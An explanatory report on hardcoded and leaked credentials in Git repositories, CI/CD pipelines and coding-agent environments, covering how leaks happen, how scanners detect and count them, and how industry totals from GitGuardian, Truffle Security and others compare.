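# Leaked credentials in source repositories and build environments, and what they give a coding agent

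## What is a leaked credential, and how does it get into code?

A credential is data that proves to a computer service that whoever presents it is allowed access. Passwords are the familiar kind, but programs use several others. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and an API key is a credential that a program sends with those requests. An access token is a credential that a service issues to an app or a user in place of a password. A private key is the confidential half of a cryptographic key pair. A connection string is a single line that contains a database's address and a username and password for it. Industry reports usually call all of these "secrets".

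Developers often type credentials straight into source code, configuration files or the scripts that build their software. A credential written there in plain text is hardcoded, and anyone who can open the file can read it. It has leaked once people or programs that should not have it can read it, even if no attacker is involved. A password in public code has leaked, and so has one in a file that two thousand employees can open but only three need. A credential stays live (also called "valid") for as long as the service accepts it, which can be years after the developer has forgotten about it. AI coding agents, which open files and run commands on a developer's behalf, may now also come across credentials that nobody intended to give them.

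### What a copied credential allows

Most credentials in code are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for presenting access tokens over the web, defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same way as any other party. The server checks the token but not who sent it, so a copied token works from any machine. Passwords and plain API keys behave the same way unless the service adds a second check, such as a code from the user's phone or a list of permitted network addresses. The holder of a private key never sends it, but uses it to sign a challenge from the server. If the key file is in a repository, though, anyone who copies it can sign too.

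How much someone can do with a copied credential depends on its scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. On the code-hosting service GitHub, scopes are named groups of permissions that an app or a token can request. Each service defines its own scopes, and there is no central registry of names, so the same name may mean different things on different services.

A credential may also expire. The token in a sample response from Jones and Hardt lasts 3,600 seconds, but the response includes a refresh token that the client can use to request a new one. Many API keys and database passwords have no expiry date and work until someone revokes or changes them. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case at Toyota. In 2017, a hardcoded credential for a data server ended up in a public GitHub repository. It gave control over the accounts of 296,019 customers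 of T-Connect, a service with features such as starting the car remotely, and Toyota took more than five years to invalidate the credential.

Revoking a credential makes it stop working. Rotating it means replacing it with a new one and switching every program that used the old one to the new one. Under the standard, a server should refuse a revoked or expired token with the error "invalid_token". If the token works but its scope is too narrow for the request, the error is "insufficient_scope". A leaked token that gets this error can still do harm, because it works for everything within its scope.

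Rotation is the more laborious of the two jobs. When GitHub's security engineers cleaned up the credentials in the company's 15,000 or more repositories, they had to find out who could rotate each credential as well as whether it still worked, and some repositories had no clear owner.

Each credential is tied to an identity, which may belong to a person or a program. A developer's personal token lets a program act as that developer. A GitHub app can act for a particular user, limited by both the app's permissions and the user's, or as a bot, independently of any user. A deploy key gives access to a single repository and is tied to that repository instead of a personal account. Security companies call the identities that programs use "non-human identities". A person can remember a password and confirm a login on a phone, but a program that runs unattended has to read its credential from somewhere,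 usually a file or an environment variable. Whoever writes a program that connects to another service has to decide where to put the key, and the source code is the most convenient place.

### Why deleting the line does not remove the credential

A repository is, roughly, a project's folder and the record of every saved version of its files. Most developers keep this record with a program called Git; all 109 respondents in the survey by Krause and colleagues used it. Each time a developer saves a set of changes, Git makes a commit, which stores a snapshot of the project's files under a 40-character identifier. The sequence of commits is called the Git history. Nearly every Git operation only adds data, and it is hard to make Git erase anything. Scott Chacon and Ben Straub, who wrote the Git manual, say this makes Git a pleasure to use because developers can experiment without fear of losing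 work.

The same property is a nuisance for credentials. Suppose a developer writes a script that sends email through an outside service and saves the work in three commits.

| Commit | What the developer does | Is the key in the current files? | Is the key in the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the script, with the email service's API key written into it | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Replaces the key with an instruction to read it from outside the code | No | Yes |
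| 3 | Corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation | No | Yes |

Someone who opens the project after the third commit sees no key in the code. But `git log -p`, which prints the changes made in each commit, shows the key twice, once where commit 1 added it and once where commit 2 removed it. A clone (a copy of the repository on somebody's computer) includes the whole history, so an agent with read access to a clone can read the old snapshots as well as the present files. A fork, which is a copy under another user's account, also keeps the commit that added the key.

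Developers often make the mistake in commit 2. For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security, a maker of scanning software, searched the code-hosting services GitLab and Bitbucket for live credentials in autumn 2025 and traced what developers had done about them. In 33% of the repositories that held one, a developer had overwritten the file and left the credential working. The sample contains only credentials that were still live, so it does not show how many other developers overwrote the file and also revoked the key.

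Rewriting a repository's history can remove the offending commit from it, but copies can survive elsewhere. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the commit can remain in other people's clones, in forks, in pull requests (proposals to merge changes) that refer to it, and in cached pages that anyone can open with the commit's identifier. A colleague with an old clone can also bring the credential back with two everyday commands, `git pull` and `git push`. An administrator can clear the cached pages and the pull requests, but cannot remove the commit from other users' clones.

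Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, used a public archive of GitHub activity to search for commits that developers had tried to delete in this way since 2020. The credentials he found in them earned $25,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security holes. GitHub advises revoking or rotating a leaked credential first. After that, the string in the history no longer grants access, and rewriting the history may not be worth the trouble.

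### Build machines and coding agents

Most teams automate the steps that turn source code into running software. In continuous integration, a service builds and tests the project whenever someone commits a change. Continuous deployment then installs the result on servers, and the two together are abbreviated CI/CD. The machine that carries out these jobs, called a runner, needs its own credentials, for instance to fetch private code, publish the finished package or log in to a cloud account.

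Teams commonly store these credentials in the settings of the CI/CD service, which passes them to the runner as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the system when it starts. This keeps the credentials out of the repository, but every program in the job can still read them. If one prints its settings while a developer is debugging, the credential ends up in the log, the job's stored transcript. Web addresses can be logged too, which is why Jones and Hardt recommend against putting tokens in them. Krause and colleagues interviewed one developer who had leaked a credential through the logs of GitHub's workflow feature.

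A job often produces a container image, which packages a program with the files it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. An image consists of layers, and each layer records the file changes made by one build step. If one step copies in a key file and a later step deletes it, the running program can't find the file, but the earlier layer still contains it, just as Git history keeps deleted files. Anyone who downloads the image can unpack that layer and recover the key.

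A coding agent, such as Claude Code, is an AI model running in software that lets it read files, run commands and change code to complete a user's tasks. It normally runs under the account of the person who started it, or on a runner with the job's permissions. Unless the tool's settings or a sandbox (a walled-off environment) restrict it, the agent can open whatever that person or job can. GitGuardian, a company that sells credential scanning, says agents are gaining deeper access to developers' machines, including terminals, files, editors, environment variables and credential stores. An app that acts for a user on GitHub is limited by both its own permissions and the user's, but an agent at the command line is limited only by the user's unless someone sets separate limits for it.

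### How credentials get in

Krause and colleagues asked developers how their leaks had happened, in what they describe as the first study of the subject to combine a survey with in-depth interviews. The study predates the spread of coding agents. The survey ran in September and October 2021, with 50 freelancers from the job platform Upwork and 59 developers from GitHub, and the 14 interviews followed in June and July 2022. Of the 109 survey respondents, 33 (30.3%) reported a past leak. The true rate may be higher or lower, because only about 1% of the 5,310 GitHub users invited took part, and having had a leak may have made people more or less likely to answer. The interviews cannot be used to check the rate, because the researchers interviewed only developers who had experienced a leak, but they are more useful for learning how leaks happen.

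The simplest way for a credential to get into code is through a quick test. A developer pastes a key into a script to check that a call to some service works, then commits the script with the key still in it. All 14 interviewees had leaked something through hardcoded values in source code or configuration files. Developers spread credentials further when they copy configuration files that contain them from other projects. Copying can also expose a credential outside the team. One interviewee's team pasted code into a gist, a page for sharing snippets on GitHub, to get help with it, and the gist turned out to be public.

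A third route is committing a configuration file by accident. Developers are told to keep credentials out of the code and load them from environment variables, which they often store on their own machines in a file named `.env` beside the code. Git ignores this file if its name is in a list called `.gitignore`. If the developer forgets to list it and runs `git add .`, which selects everything in the folder, the next commit will include the file and all the project's credentials. One survey respondent wrote, "I mistakenly pushed my .env file which includes all of my API keys". Five of the 14 interviewees had leaked credentials by accidentally committing a configuration file, and another had pushed his whole password-manager database to a public repository.

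Developers also hardcode credentials by following setup guides. GitGuardian found that popular guides to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI tools to outside services, often recommend writing API keys directly into the configuration file that lists the services, or into the command that starts the connection. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do, can leak credentials in ways that older scanning tools do not look for. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes credentials inside ordinary prose instructions, and scripts that print a credential to the screen, from where it passes into the text that the model reads.

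The interviews suggest that developers do this, though most know better, because of inexperience and the time and money that prevention takes. Eight of the 14 had used no preventive measure before their leak, and four blamed colleagues, often new ones, who did not know what a leak could lead to. "We took all the measures after the secret leakage", said one who had worked at a startup. Almost all complained of the time and money it takes to adopt a tool for managing credentials, which can mean rewriting existing projects. One described a colleague who got around the rules by opening another repository outside the organisation. GitGuardian, writing about 2025, similarly attributes leaks in code written with AI help to developers under time pressure, who still decide what to accept and push.

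The measures that survey respondents named fit this picture, with low-effort ones mentioned far more often. Sixty of the 109 (55.0%) mentioned keeping credentials outside the code, and 32 (29.4%) mentioned blocking them from the repository, for example with `.gitignore`. Only 16 (14.7%) named scanning or other monitoring, and six (5.5%) named short-lived or regularly rotated credentials. As a response to a leak, 59 (54.1%) named renewal or revocation. Respondents with no leak of their own answered for other people or said what they would do, so this figure doesn't measure how many leaks end in revocation. The interviewees had all experienced a leak, and ten had revoked or replaced the credential while three had done neither.

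Some of them had also needed luck to notice the leak. Seven heard about it from GitHub, which scans public code for credentials in known formats. Four found it while doing something else, such as reading logs to find a bug, and two were told by strangers who had seen the credential in the repository.

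## How are leaked credentials detected and counted?

Other scanners, like the GitHub scan that alerted seven of the interviewees, start from known credential formats, and they add methods for credentials that have no known format. Every method makes mistakes, which carry over into the totals that companies publish. Two measures describe these mistakes. Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are real credentials, and recall is the share of real credentials that the scanner finds.

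### Prefixes, checksums and patterns

Some providers give all their credentials the same prefix. For example, an access key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, might begin with `AKIA`. A provider can also include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the string. A scanner can repeat the calculation and discard strings with the right format but the wrong checksum, without contacting anyone. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company uses prefixes, checksums and patterns to detect credentials tied to a known service, which it calls "specific". It calls the rest, such as passwords and private keys, "generic".

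Scanners' patterns are usually regular expressions, a compact notation for describing text. One rule for the payment service Stripe is `(sk|pk)_(test|live)_[0-9a-z]{10,32}`. It matches "sk" or "pk", then "test" or "live", then 10 to 32 letters or digits, with underscores between the parts. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran nine scanners on the same code and examined their errors by hand. They point out that the Stripe rule also matches `sk_live_` followed by a row of 1s, an obvious dummy.

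Many credentials have no distinctive prefix. An API key for the fitness app Strava is 40 letters and digits, and so is a Git commit identifier. A scanner can therefore require the provider's name to appear nearby. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with 134 rules for fixed formats and 52 that need such a keyword. Keywords reduce false positives but don't eliminate them. TruffleHog, Truffle Security's open-source scanner, reported part of a link to GitLab's documentation as a GitLab token because the fragment `add-a-file-using-the-` was a suitable length and the word "gitlab" appeared near it.

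The loosest rules check only names. One of the nine scanners, Whispers, flags anything whose name ends in "key" or "token", so it reports placeholders such as "testkey". Password rules match "pass" or "pwd", so they also flag the Unix command `pwd`, which prints the current folder.

### Entropy, and why ordinary passwords escape

A scanner can also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly a string uses its characters:

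*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the fraction of the string that a given character makes up, and the sum runs over each distinct character in it. The result is in bits per character.

The string "password" has a Shannon entropy of 2.75 bits per character. Six of its eight characters occur once, so each has *p* = 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, or 2.25 together. The letter "s" occurs twice, so it has *p* = 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits.

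A hexadecimal string uses sixteen symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. If each appears equally often, each contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits, for a total entropy of 4 bits. A random 40-character hexadecimal string uses the symbols slightly unevenly, so its entropy is usually about 3.7. The default threshold in Gorijala's scanner is 3.5, so the scanner keeps the hexadecimal string as a candidate and discards "password".

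Even a randomly generated password can fall below the 3.5-bit threshold. The entropy of an eight-character string is at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a string needs at least twelve different characters to exceed 3.5. Entropy calculated this way doesn't measure how hard a string is to guess. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) even includes short strings with an entropy below 3.5 in its definition of a password.

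Entropy checks also produce false alarms. Basak and colleagues compared a random-looking string of 47 characters with "ThisIsAReallyLongString". Both have an entropy of about 4.1 bits, so no threshold could usefully separate them. Git commit identifiers, which are long hexadecimal strings common in repositories, also score high. Most scanners therefore combine entropy with patterns and names.

### Nine scanners on the same code

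To measure precision and recall, someone has to decide which strings are real credentials. In *SecretBench*, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) did this for 818 public GitHub repositories. They searched a large copy of GitHub's open-source code with 761 regular expressions and removed forks, inactive projects and most one-person projects. They chose a small set from the rest that still included rare types of credential, then ran two scanners, TruffleHog and Gitleaks, which flagged 97,479 strings.

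Two of the researchers checked every string and its surrounding code, and labelled 15,084 strings (15.5%) as true credentials. Their labels agreed closely before they discussed their differences. They also emailed the developers behind 200 strings. Of the 56 who replied, 44 agreed with the label, six disagreed and six were unsure. The researchers never tested the credentials on the services they were for, so "true" means that a string looked real in context, and it may have stopped working years earlier.

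The comparison tested 2022 and early 2023 versions of nine scanners against these labels. The table gives recall in two ways. A scanner might find a credential in one place but miss copies of it in other files or commits. The last column counts each missed copy as a miss.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall, found at least once | Recall, every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 3% |
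| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| "Commercial X" | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% | not available |
| Whispers | 416,516 | below 1% | 38% | 1% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | below 1% | 67% | not available |

GitHub's scanner, which relies on known formats, was right in three quarters of its alerts but missed nearly two thirds of the distinct credentials. SpectralOps found two thirds of them but raised about 1.5 million alerts. The scanners also found different credentials. Gitleaks reported only 18% of the distinct true credentials that ggshield found, so an organisation that runs a single scanner will miss many. Some misses had simple causes. ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was one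 of the five file types with the most true credentials.

Gitleaks probably does better on SecretBench than it would on other data, because Gitleaks and TruffleHog supplied the dataset's candidates. A credential that both tools missed is not in the dataset, so it cannot count against them, and if another scanner finds it, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. The tool in *AssetHarvester* (2024), which follows a value through a program to the place where it is used, found 86 credentials that SecretBench lacks.

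SecretBench also contains few passwords, only 150 among its 15,084 true credentials. In CredData, a second labelled dataset, passwords make up 30% of the 4,583 true credentials. Biringa and Kul reproduce results on CredData in which Gitleaks has 24% recall and a version of TruffleHog has under 1%. The tool versions differ, but the shortage of passwords in SecretBench probably explains part of the gap in recall between the two datasets. CredSweeper did best on CredData, with 92% precision and 81% recall, but Samsung publishes both, so that result needs to be checked on someone else's data.

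None of these tests covers credentials that never appear in a repository. During a website's release build, the build software can copy a key from the build machine's settings into the JavaScript that visitors' browsers download. Gorijala built his scanner to read this traffic. On 198 values from one client's web applications, it reached 79.8% recall and 86.8% precision, but he tested his own tool, and 40 of the values are identifiers that grant no access by themselves.

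### Classifiers and language models

False alarms are the main practical problem. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used TruffleHog to scan a large sample of repositories from GitHub, GitLab and the Chinese service Gitee, and two reviewers checked 2,000 randomly chosen findings. Fewer than 3.4% were real credentials. Most of the others were default values, placeholders, debugging information or repetitive strings. Few developers will check thirty alerts to find one real credential, and those who stop checking will miss real leaks.

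A person who reads the surrounding code can often tell a real credential from a harmless string at once, and machine-learning classifiers try to do the same. GitGuardian runs its generic findings through a model that filters out harmless strings, accepting that it will also remove some ambiguous cases, such as test credentials. The company reports a precision of about 99% in internal evaluations, while ggshield, which uses GitGuardian's detection service, scored 19% on SecretBench. The filter has improved since that test, and SecretBench counts some real finds as false alarms, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Without an outside test of the current filter, it is hard to say how much of the difference is improvement.

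Language models can also use the surrounding code to judge whether a string is a credential. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models 3,000 candidate strings from SecretBench, each with 200 characters of code around it. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 93% precision and 95% recall after seeing a few worked examples. A much smaller open model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, did better after training on SecretBench, correctly classifying 1,463 of 1,500 credentials and 1,496 of 1,500 other strings.

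Half of the test strings were true credentials, a far higher share than a scanner would encounter in practice. If GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 72% at SecretBench's own mix and to about 33% if 3.4% of the candidates were real, as in the sample that Wang and colleagues checked. The trained model's precision would still be about 93% at the lower rate, but its test may have been easier than it seems. Each true credential occurs three or four times in SecretBench on average, and the researchers split the strings at random, so the training data probably included some of the test credentials.

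What counts as a credential is also partly a matter of opinion. The model treated certain Stripe keys beginning with `pk_test_` as public, in line with Stripe's documentation, while SecretBench labels them as sensitive. In another case, a login function accepts the username "user123" and the password "password", and the model classified it as harmless. Rahman and colleagues present this as a success, but it is more worrying, because anyone who read the code could log in if the function were in use.

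Wang and colleagues' system uses language models to check each TruffleHog finding for a valid format and for placeholder words. If the result is still unclear, the system reads the surrounding text, then searches the project for code that uses the credential. A private key looks the same in a tutorial and in a payment system, but it is probably real if the file `pay.py` loads it to sign payments. The system reached 96% precision and 95% recall. The test had only 97 cases, so correctly identifying one more or one fewer real credential would change the recall by nearly two points. All the cases came from TruffleHog's output, so the recall doesn't account for credentials that TruffleHog missed.

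### Asking the provider whether a credential works

To find out whether a credential still works, a scanner has to send it to the service, usually with a harmless request such as asking which account it belongs to. The service can refuse a working credential, for example with an "insufficient_scope" error when a token lacks permission for that request. According to GitHub's *Remediation made simple*, GitHub checks its own tokens this way and shows the result beside the alert so that security teams can deal with working tokens first.

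A positive result from a validity check is strong evidence that the string is a real credential, but a missing result is much harder to interpret. GitHub, for instance, can't always tell whether a token works if it belongs to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. An outside scanner can't reach a database inside a company's network, so it may wrongly conclude that the database's password no longer works. Passwords and private keys often don't show where they are used, so there may be no service to test them against. Researchers at GitGuardian and Google identified where some private keys were used by matching a million leaked keys against public logs of website certificates. About 4.5% belonged to certificates that browsers trust, and 2,600 of these certificates were still valid in September 2025.

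Someone also has to write a check for each service and update it when the service changes. GitGuardian counts more than 1,270 providers in the code it scans and argues that the checks will always lag behind. It says a company that fixes only the credentials confirmed as live will leave 46% of the critical ones unfixed, a figure based on open cases among its business customers in the United States. GitGuardian rates a credential as critical if it scores at least 85 out of 100 on the company's own risk scale, which is based on factors such as the credential's type, its age and the file it is in.

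GitGuardian sells this risk scoring as the remedy, but no outside party has shown that a score of 85 predicts damage. Its own numbers also partly support live checks. Of the 1.3 million credentials it could not check, it rated 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk, so more than 92% were neither. A team with little time would still do well to start with the confirmed credentials, as long as it doesn't treat the rest as safe. Confirmed credentials also differ in risk, since by GitGuardian's estimate about 10% of them open only something unimportant, such as a test environment.

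### One leak, several counts

Suppose a developer pastes one database password into three files in one repository, and a colleague copies one of those files into another repository. A report could count this as four occurrences, one unique credential or two affected repositories. If it counts only live credentials, the total is one or zero, depending on whether the scanner can reach the database to test the password.

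GitGuardian examined credentials that Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through JavaScript packages, had collected from 6,943 machines. It found 294,842 occurrences, 33,185 unique credentials and at least 3,760 live ones. There were nearly 80 times as many occurrences as live credentials, and an article could report either figure as the number of credentials stolen. The live count is a minimum, for the reasons above.

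The share of repositories with at least one credential doesn't distinguish a repository with one old test key from one with hundreds of working passwords. An average per repository can be dominated by a few repositories. In the TruffleHog scan by Wang and colleagues, repositories with more than 50 findings accounted for 76% of all findings, many of them false. GitGuardian leaves out repositories with abnormally high numbers for this reason.

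GitGuardian reports that 1.5% of public commits in 2025 exposed a credential, but it seems to have treated that share and the number of credentials per commit as the same measure. Dividing its yearly total of 28.65 million credentials by its 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%. The share of commits should be lower, because one commit can contain several credentials.

### How a better filter changed the growth rate

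GitGuardian originally counted 23,770,171 new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2024, 25% more than the year before. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) call this "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the result depends on which credentials the detectors know and how the company handles duplicates. The count also depends on how the company filters out false alarms. For its 2026 report, GitGuardian improved its filter and reapplied it to all its data back to 2021, which reduced the 2024 count to about 21 million, roughly a tenth lower.

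The new count for 2025 is 28,649,024. That is 34% above the revised figure for 2024, a rise GitGuardian calls the largest yearly increase it has recorded. It is about 21% above the original 2024 figure, which would be a slower rise than the 25% reported a year earlier. The 34% is the better estimate because GitGuardian counted both years with the same filter, whereas the 21% compares a strict count with a looser one. The 34% still assumes that the filter works equally well on code from both years, which only GitGuardian can check.

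Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, so the number of credentials per commit fell by about 6% even at the higher growth rate. GitGuardian gains commercially from a large and growing total, but the revision doesn't look like an attempt to inflate the numbers, because it lowered the earlier counts. Lowering them also made the latest increase look steeper, and the press and the company's own website lead with that increase.

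## How many credentials are exposed in public code?

GitGuardian's revised series begins in 2021, with about 11 million new credentials in public GitHub commits. The count rose to about 14 million in 2022, 18 million in 2023 and 21 million in 2024, and then to 28.65 million in 2025. Each figure covers only credentials that developers added that year, so the five-year total is about 93 million, or somewhat less if GitGuardian counted some credentials again when they reappeared in a later year.

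Most of the increase in exposed credentials seems to come from more people committing more code. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly number of new credentials rose by 152%, while the number of developers active in public GitHub repositories rose by 98%. Developers made 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, up from 514 million in 2019. GitGuardian says the number of credentials per repository has hardly changed in recent years, and it partly credits GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing credentials in known formats.

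GitGuardian found at least one credential in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025. Its average a year earlier was 4.6%, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* (2025). The stricter filter should have lowered the newer figure, so the rise probably reflects either more leaks or the 105 detectors that GitGuardian added in 2025. GitGuardian scans new commits, so repositories untouched for years probably don't count towards either percentage.

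GitHub reported that more than 39 million credentials leaked in 2024, while GitGuardian's total was 21 million. The two companies probably didn't count the same code, because GitHub can see private repositories as well as public ones and its figure is for leaks "across GitHub".

### Credentials that still work

In 2026, Truffle Security searched The Stack v3, a public dataset of GitHub source code for training AI models, and tested the credentials it found against the services they were for. The dataset contains 224.6 million repositories and 58.47 billion files, collected up to 7 August 2025, according to the Cybernews article *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*. Truffle Security found 543,699 distinct credentials that still worked, about one for every 413 repositories.

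Truffle Security's blog, *The Dig*, lists the company's report under the title "GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them." The company counted only credentials that still worked, so the title's second sentence is true by construction. It also found a great many that had stopped working. *Репозитории на GitHub раскрывают более 543 000 учетных данных* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, reports that the dataset contained 101,886 tokens for npm, the registry where JavaScript developers publish their packages, and that only one still worked.

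Cybernews lists the number of live credentials for some of the types:

| Type | Live credentials | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Google keys with access to Gemini | 69,041 | Google's AI models, at the owner's expense |
| MongoDB connection strings | 51,067 | A database |
| PostgreSQL connection strings | 11,465 | A database |
| SendGrid keys | 9,189 | A service for sending email |
| AWS access keys | 6,819 | An account on Amazon's cloud |
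| MySQL connection strings | 1,806 | A database |
| GitHub tokens | 260 | Code and settings on GitHub |

These seven types account for only 28% of the total. MongoDB ranks second, so no unlisted type can exceed its count of 51,067, and the remaining 394,000 credentials must span at least eight more types. Database credentials would probably rank high in any such list. MongoDB was also the most commonly leaked type in public repositories in GitGuardian's data for 2024.

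The 69,041 credentials in the top row of the table are more likely to be Google API keys than keys for Google Cloud service accounts, which are accounts for programs. Хакер describes them as service-account credentials, and Cybernews uses both that description and "Google API keys with Gemini access". Cybernews explains that Gemini keys begin with the same characters as Google Maps keys, so GitHub has trouble telling them apart. That fits API keys but not service-account keys, which are files in a quite different format.

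Truffle Security also found more than three million other Google API keys that gave access only to Maps and similar services, and it excluded them. Developers put Maps keys in web pages on purpose, and the company says that "a Maps key in public code is not a secret in the first place". So whether a string counts as a leaked credential can depend on which services its owner's project can access, and nobody can tell that from the string.

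The low number of GitHub tokens is probably due in part to push protection, which recognises them by their prefix. GitHub has applied it by default to pushes to public repositories since February 2024. It does not block connection strings, Google API keys or private keys by default, and 51.8% of the live credentials are of types like these.

Хакер also reports that the density of live credentials rose from 3.72 per million files in 2015 to 11.62 in 2025, and takes this as a sign that the problem is getting worse. Some of the rise would have occurred even if developers had leaked credentials at a constant rate, because credentials from 2015 have had ten more years to expire or be replaced than those from 2025. Separating this effect from changes in the leak rate would require the number of dead credentials for each year.

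The overall rate is similar on other platforms. Marshall's *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets* found more than 17,000 live credentials, about one for every 330 repositories. His *Scanning 2.6 million public Bitbucket Cloud repositories for secrets* (2025) found more than 6,000, about one for every 440. Companies paid him over $19,000 in bounties for reporting what he found, so at least some of these credentials gave access to something their owners cared about. Marshall used Truffle Security's own scanner, so all three scans probably miss the same types of credential, which makes the agreement between their rates weaker evidence than it looks.

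### Why one total is fifty times the other

GitGuardian's total for 2025 is about 53 times Truffle Security's. The real gap is larger, because Truffle Security's total includes credentials from as far back as 2009. GitGuardian's five-year total is about 170 times Truffle Security's.

Most of the gap comes from credentials that don't work or can't be tested. GitGuardian counts a credential whether or not the service still accepts it. Its 2025 total also includes about 12.8 million generic credentials, which scanners often can't test. Without them, the total is 15.9 million credentials with a known provider, which is still 29 times Truffle Security's figure. Many of these would have stopped working by the time of a test like Truffle Security's. The npm tokens are the extreme case, since GitGuardian's method would count 101,886 of them and Truffle Security's would count one.

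Dead credentials probably don't explain the whole gap between GitGuardian's count and Truffle Security's. GitGuardian tested the credentials it found in MCP configuration files in 2025, and 8.8% worked when it detected them. If the same share of all 28.65 million had worked, about 2.5 million credentials from that year alone would have been live, nearly five times what Truffle Security found for all years together. The share may differ in other code, but it would have to be much lower there to close the gap.

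Deleted lines may explain part of the remainder. Cybernews sorts the files in The Stack v3 by the year they were last modified, which suggests that the dataset contains one version of each file. If so, it lacks credentials that developers committed and later removed, although these remain in the Git history. GitGuardian scans each commit as it arrives, so it counts a key even if the developer deletes it ten minutes later.

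Truffle Security's total also depends on its decision to leave out the Google keys. Counting every string in Google's format would have made the total more than six times as large.

GitGuardian's figure is the better guide to how often developers leak credentials, if its filter works as well as the company says, and Truffle Security's is better for estimating how many leaked credentials a stranger could use. Truffle Security's figure is a minimum because it excludes passwords the company could not test and everything developers committed after 7 August 2025. The company's blog also mentions a programme to revoke 1.4 million live credentials that Truffle Security tracks, so the GitHub dataset accounts for well under half of those it knows about.

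### What has changed since the first large measurement

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) carried out the first large-scale study of leaked credentials on GitHub. They scanned public commits in real time for nearly six months, as GitGuardian does year-round, and searched a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories, much as Truffle Security searched The Stack v3. Although they looked only for private keys and for API keys with distinctive formats from eleven platforms, they found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new credentials appearing every day.

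GitGuardian's 28.65 million is about 78,000 a day. Comparing that with the 2019 figure would exaggerate the growth, because GitGuardian looks for far more types of credential, including ordinary passwords. Commits are easier to compare, and there were nearly four times as many public commits in 2025 as in 2019. GitHub has also begun to block the kind of credential that Meli and colleagues studied, API keys with a recognisable format, but database passwords and other strings without one still get through. Developers now also use many services that didn't exist in 2019, most obviously AI services.

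### Keys for AI services

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024 and about 4.5% of all the leaked credentials it found that year. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model company that became widely known only early that year. GitGuardian says there is always a delay before protections such as GitHub's cover a new provider.

Leaked keys increased fastest for services that developers connect to models. Those for Brave Search, which supplies models with web results, rose by 1,255%. Those for Supabase, a hosted database popular with people who build apps with AI help, rose by 992%, and those for Firecrawl, which extracts text from websites, by 796%. Leaked credentials for this kind of supporting infrastructure grew about five times as fast as those for model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these services had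 few users a year earlier, so large percentage increases are expected.

Some of the 81% growth may also come from better detection. GitGuardian added many AI detectors in 2025, and it says that keys it might once have classed as generic now count towards a named provider. It also puts AI services at 3.4% of the credentials it can tie to a provider, which would be about 540,000, less than half of its 1.28 million total. The rest may be generic credentials that its classifier assigned to AI, but GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. The increase is believable, but its exact rate is less certain.

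GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct credentials in MCP configuration files in 2025, fewer than one in a thousand of all the credentials it found that year. When GitGuardian detected them, 2,117 of the 24,008 worked. These gave access to databases, search services such as Brave and Perplexity, and workplace tools such as Figma and Notion. The monthly count peaked in August but stayed high for the rest of the year. GitGuardian doesn't say how many configuration files it examined, so its figures don't show how likely a given file is to contain a credential.

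Personal AI assistants have caused similar but smaller leaks. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users run themselves, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian found more than 180 credentials in workspaces that users had made public. One was a Notion token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation.

Counts based on files on GitHub miss some of the leaks in agent skills. A skill's script can print a credential where the model can read it even if nobody committed the credential, so a scan of public code may find only the faulty script.

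### Claude Code's saved approvals

Coding agents can also write credentials into files. Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approved command in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example in which the agent fetches a list of issues from GitLab using a command that contains the access token, so the saved approval contains the token too.

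Claude Code tries to keep the file out of Git by adding it to a list of ignored files in the user's own settings. That list stays on the user's computer, so Git won't ignore the file in a colleague's clone or on the user's other machines. The list also has no effect if someone has already committed the file.

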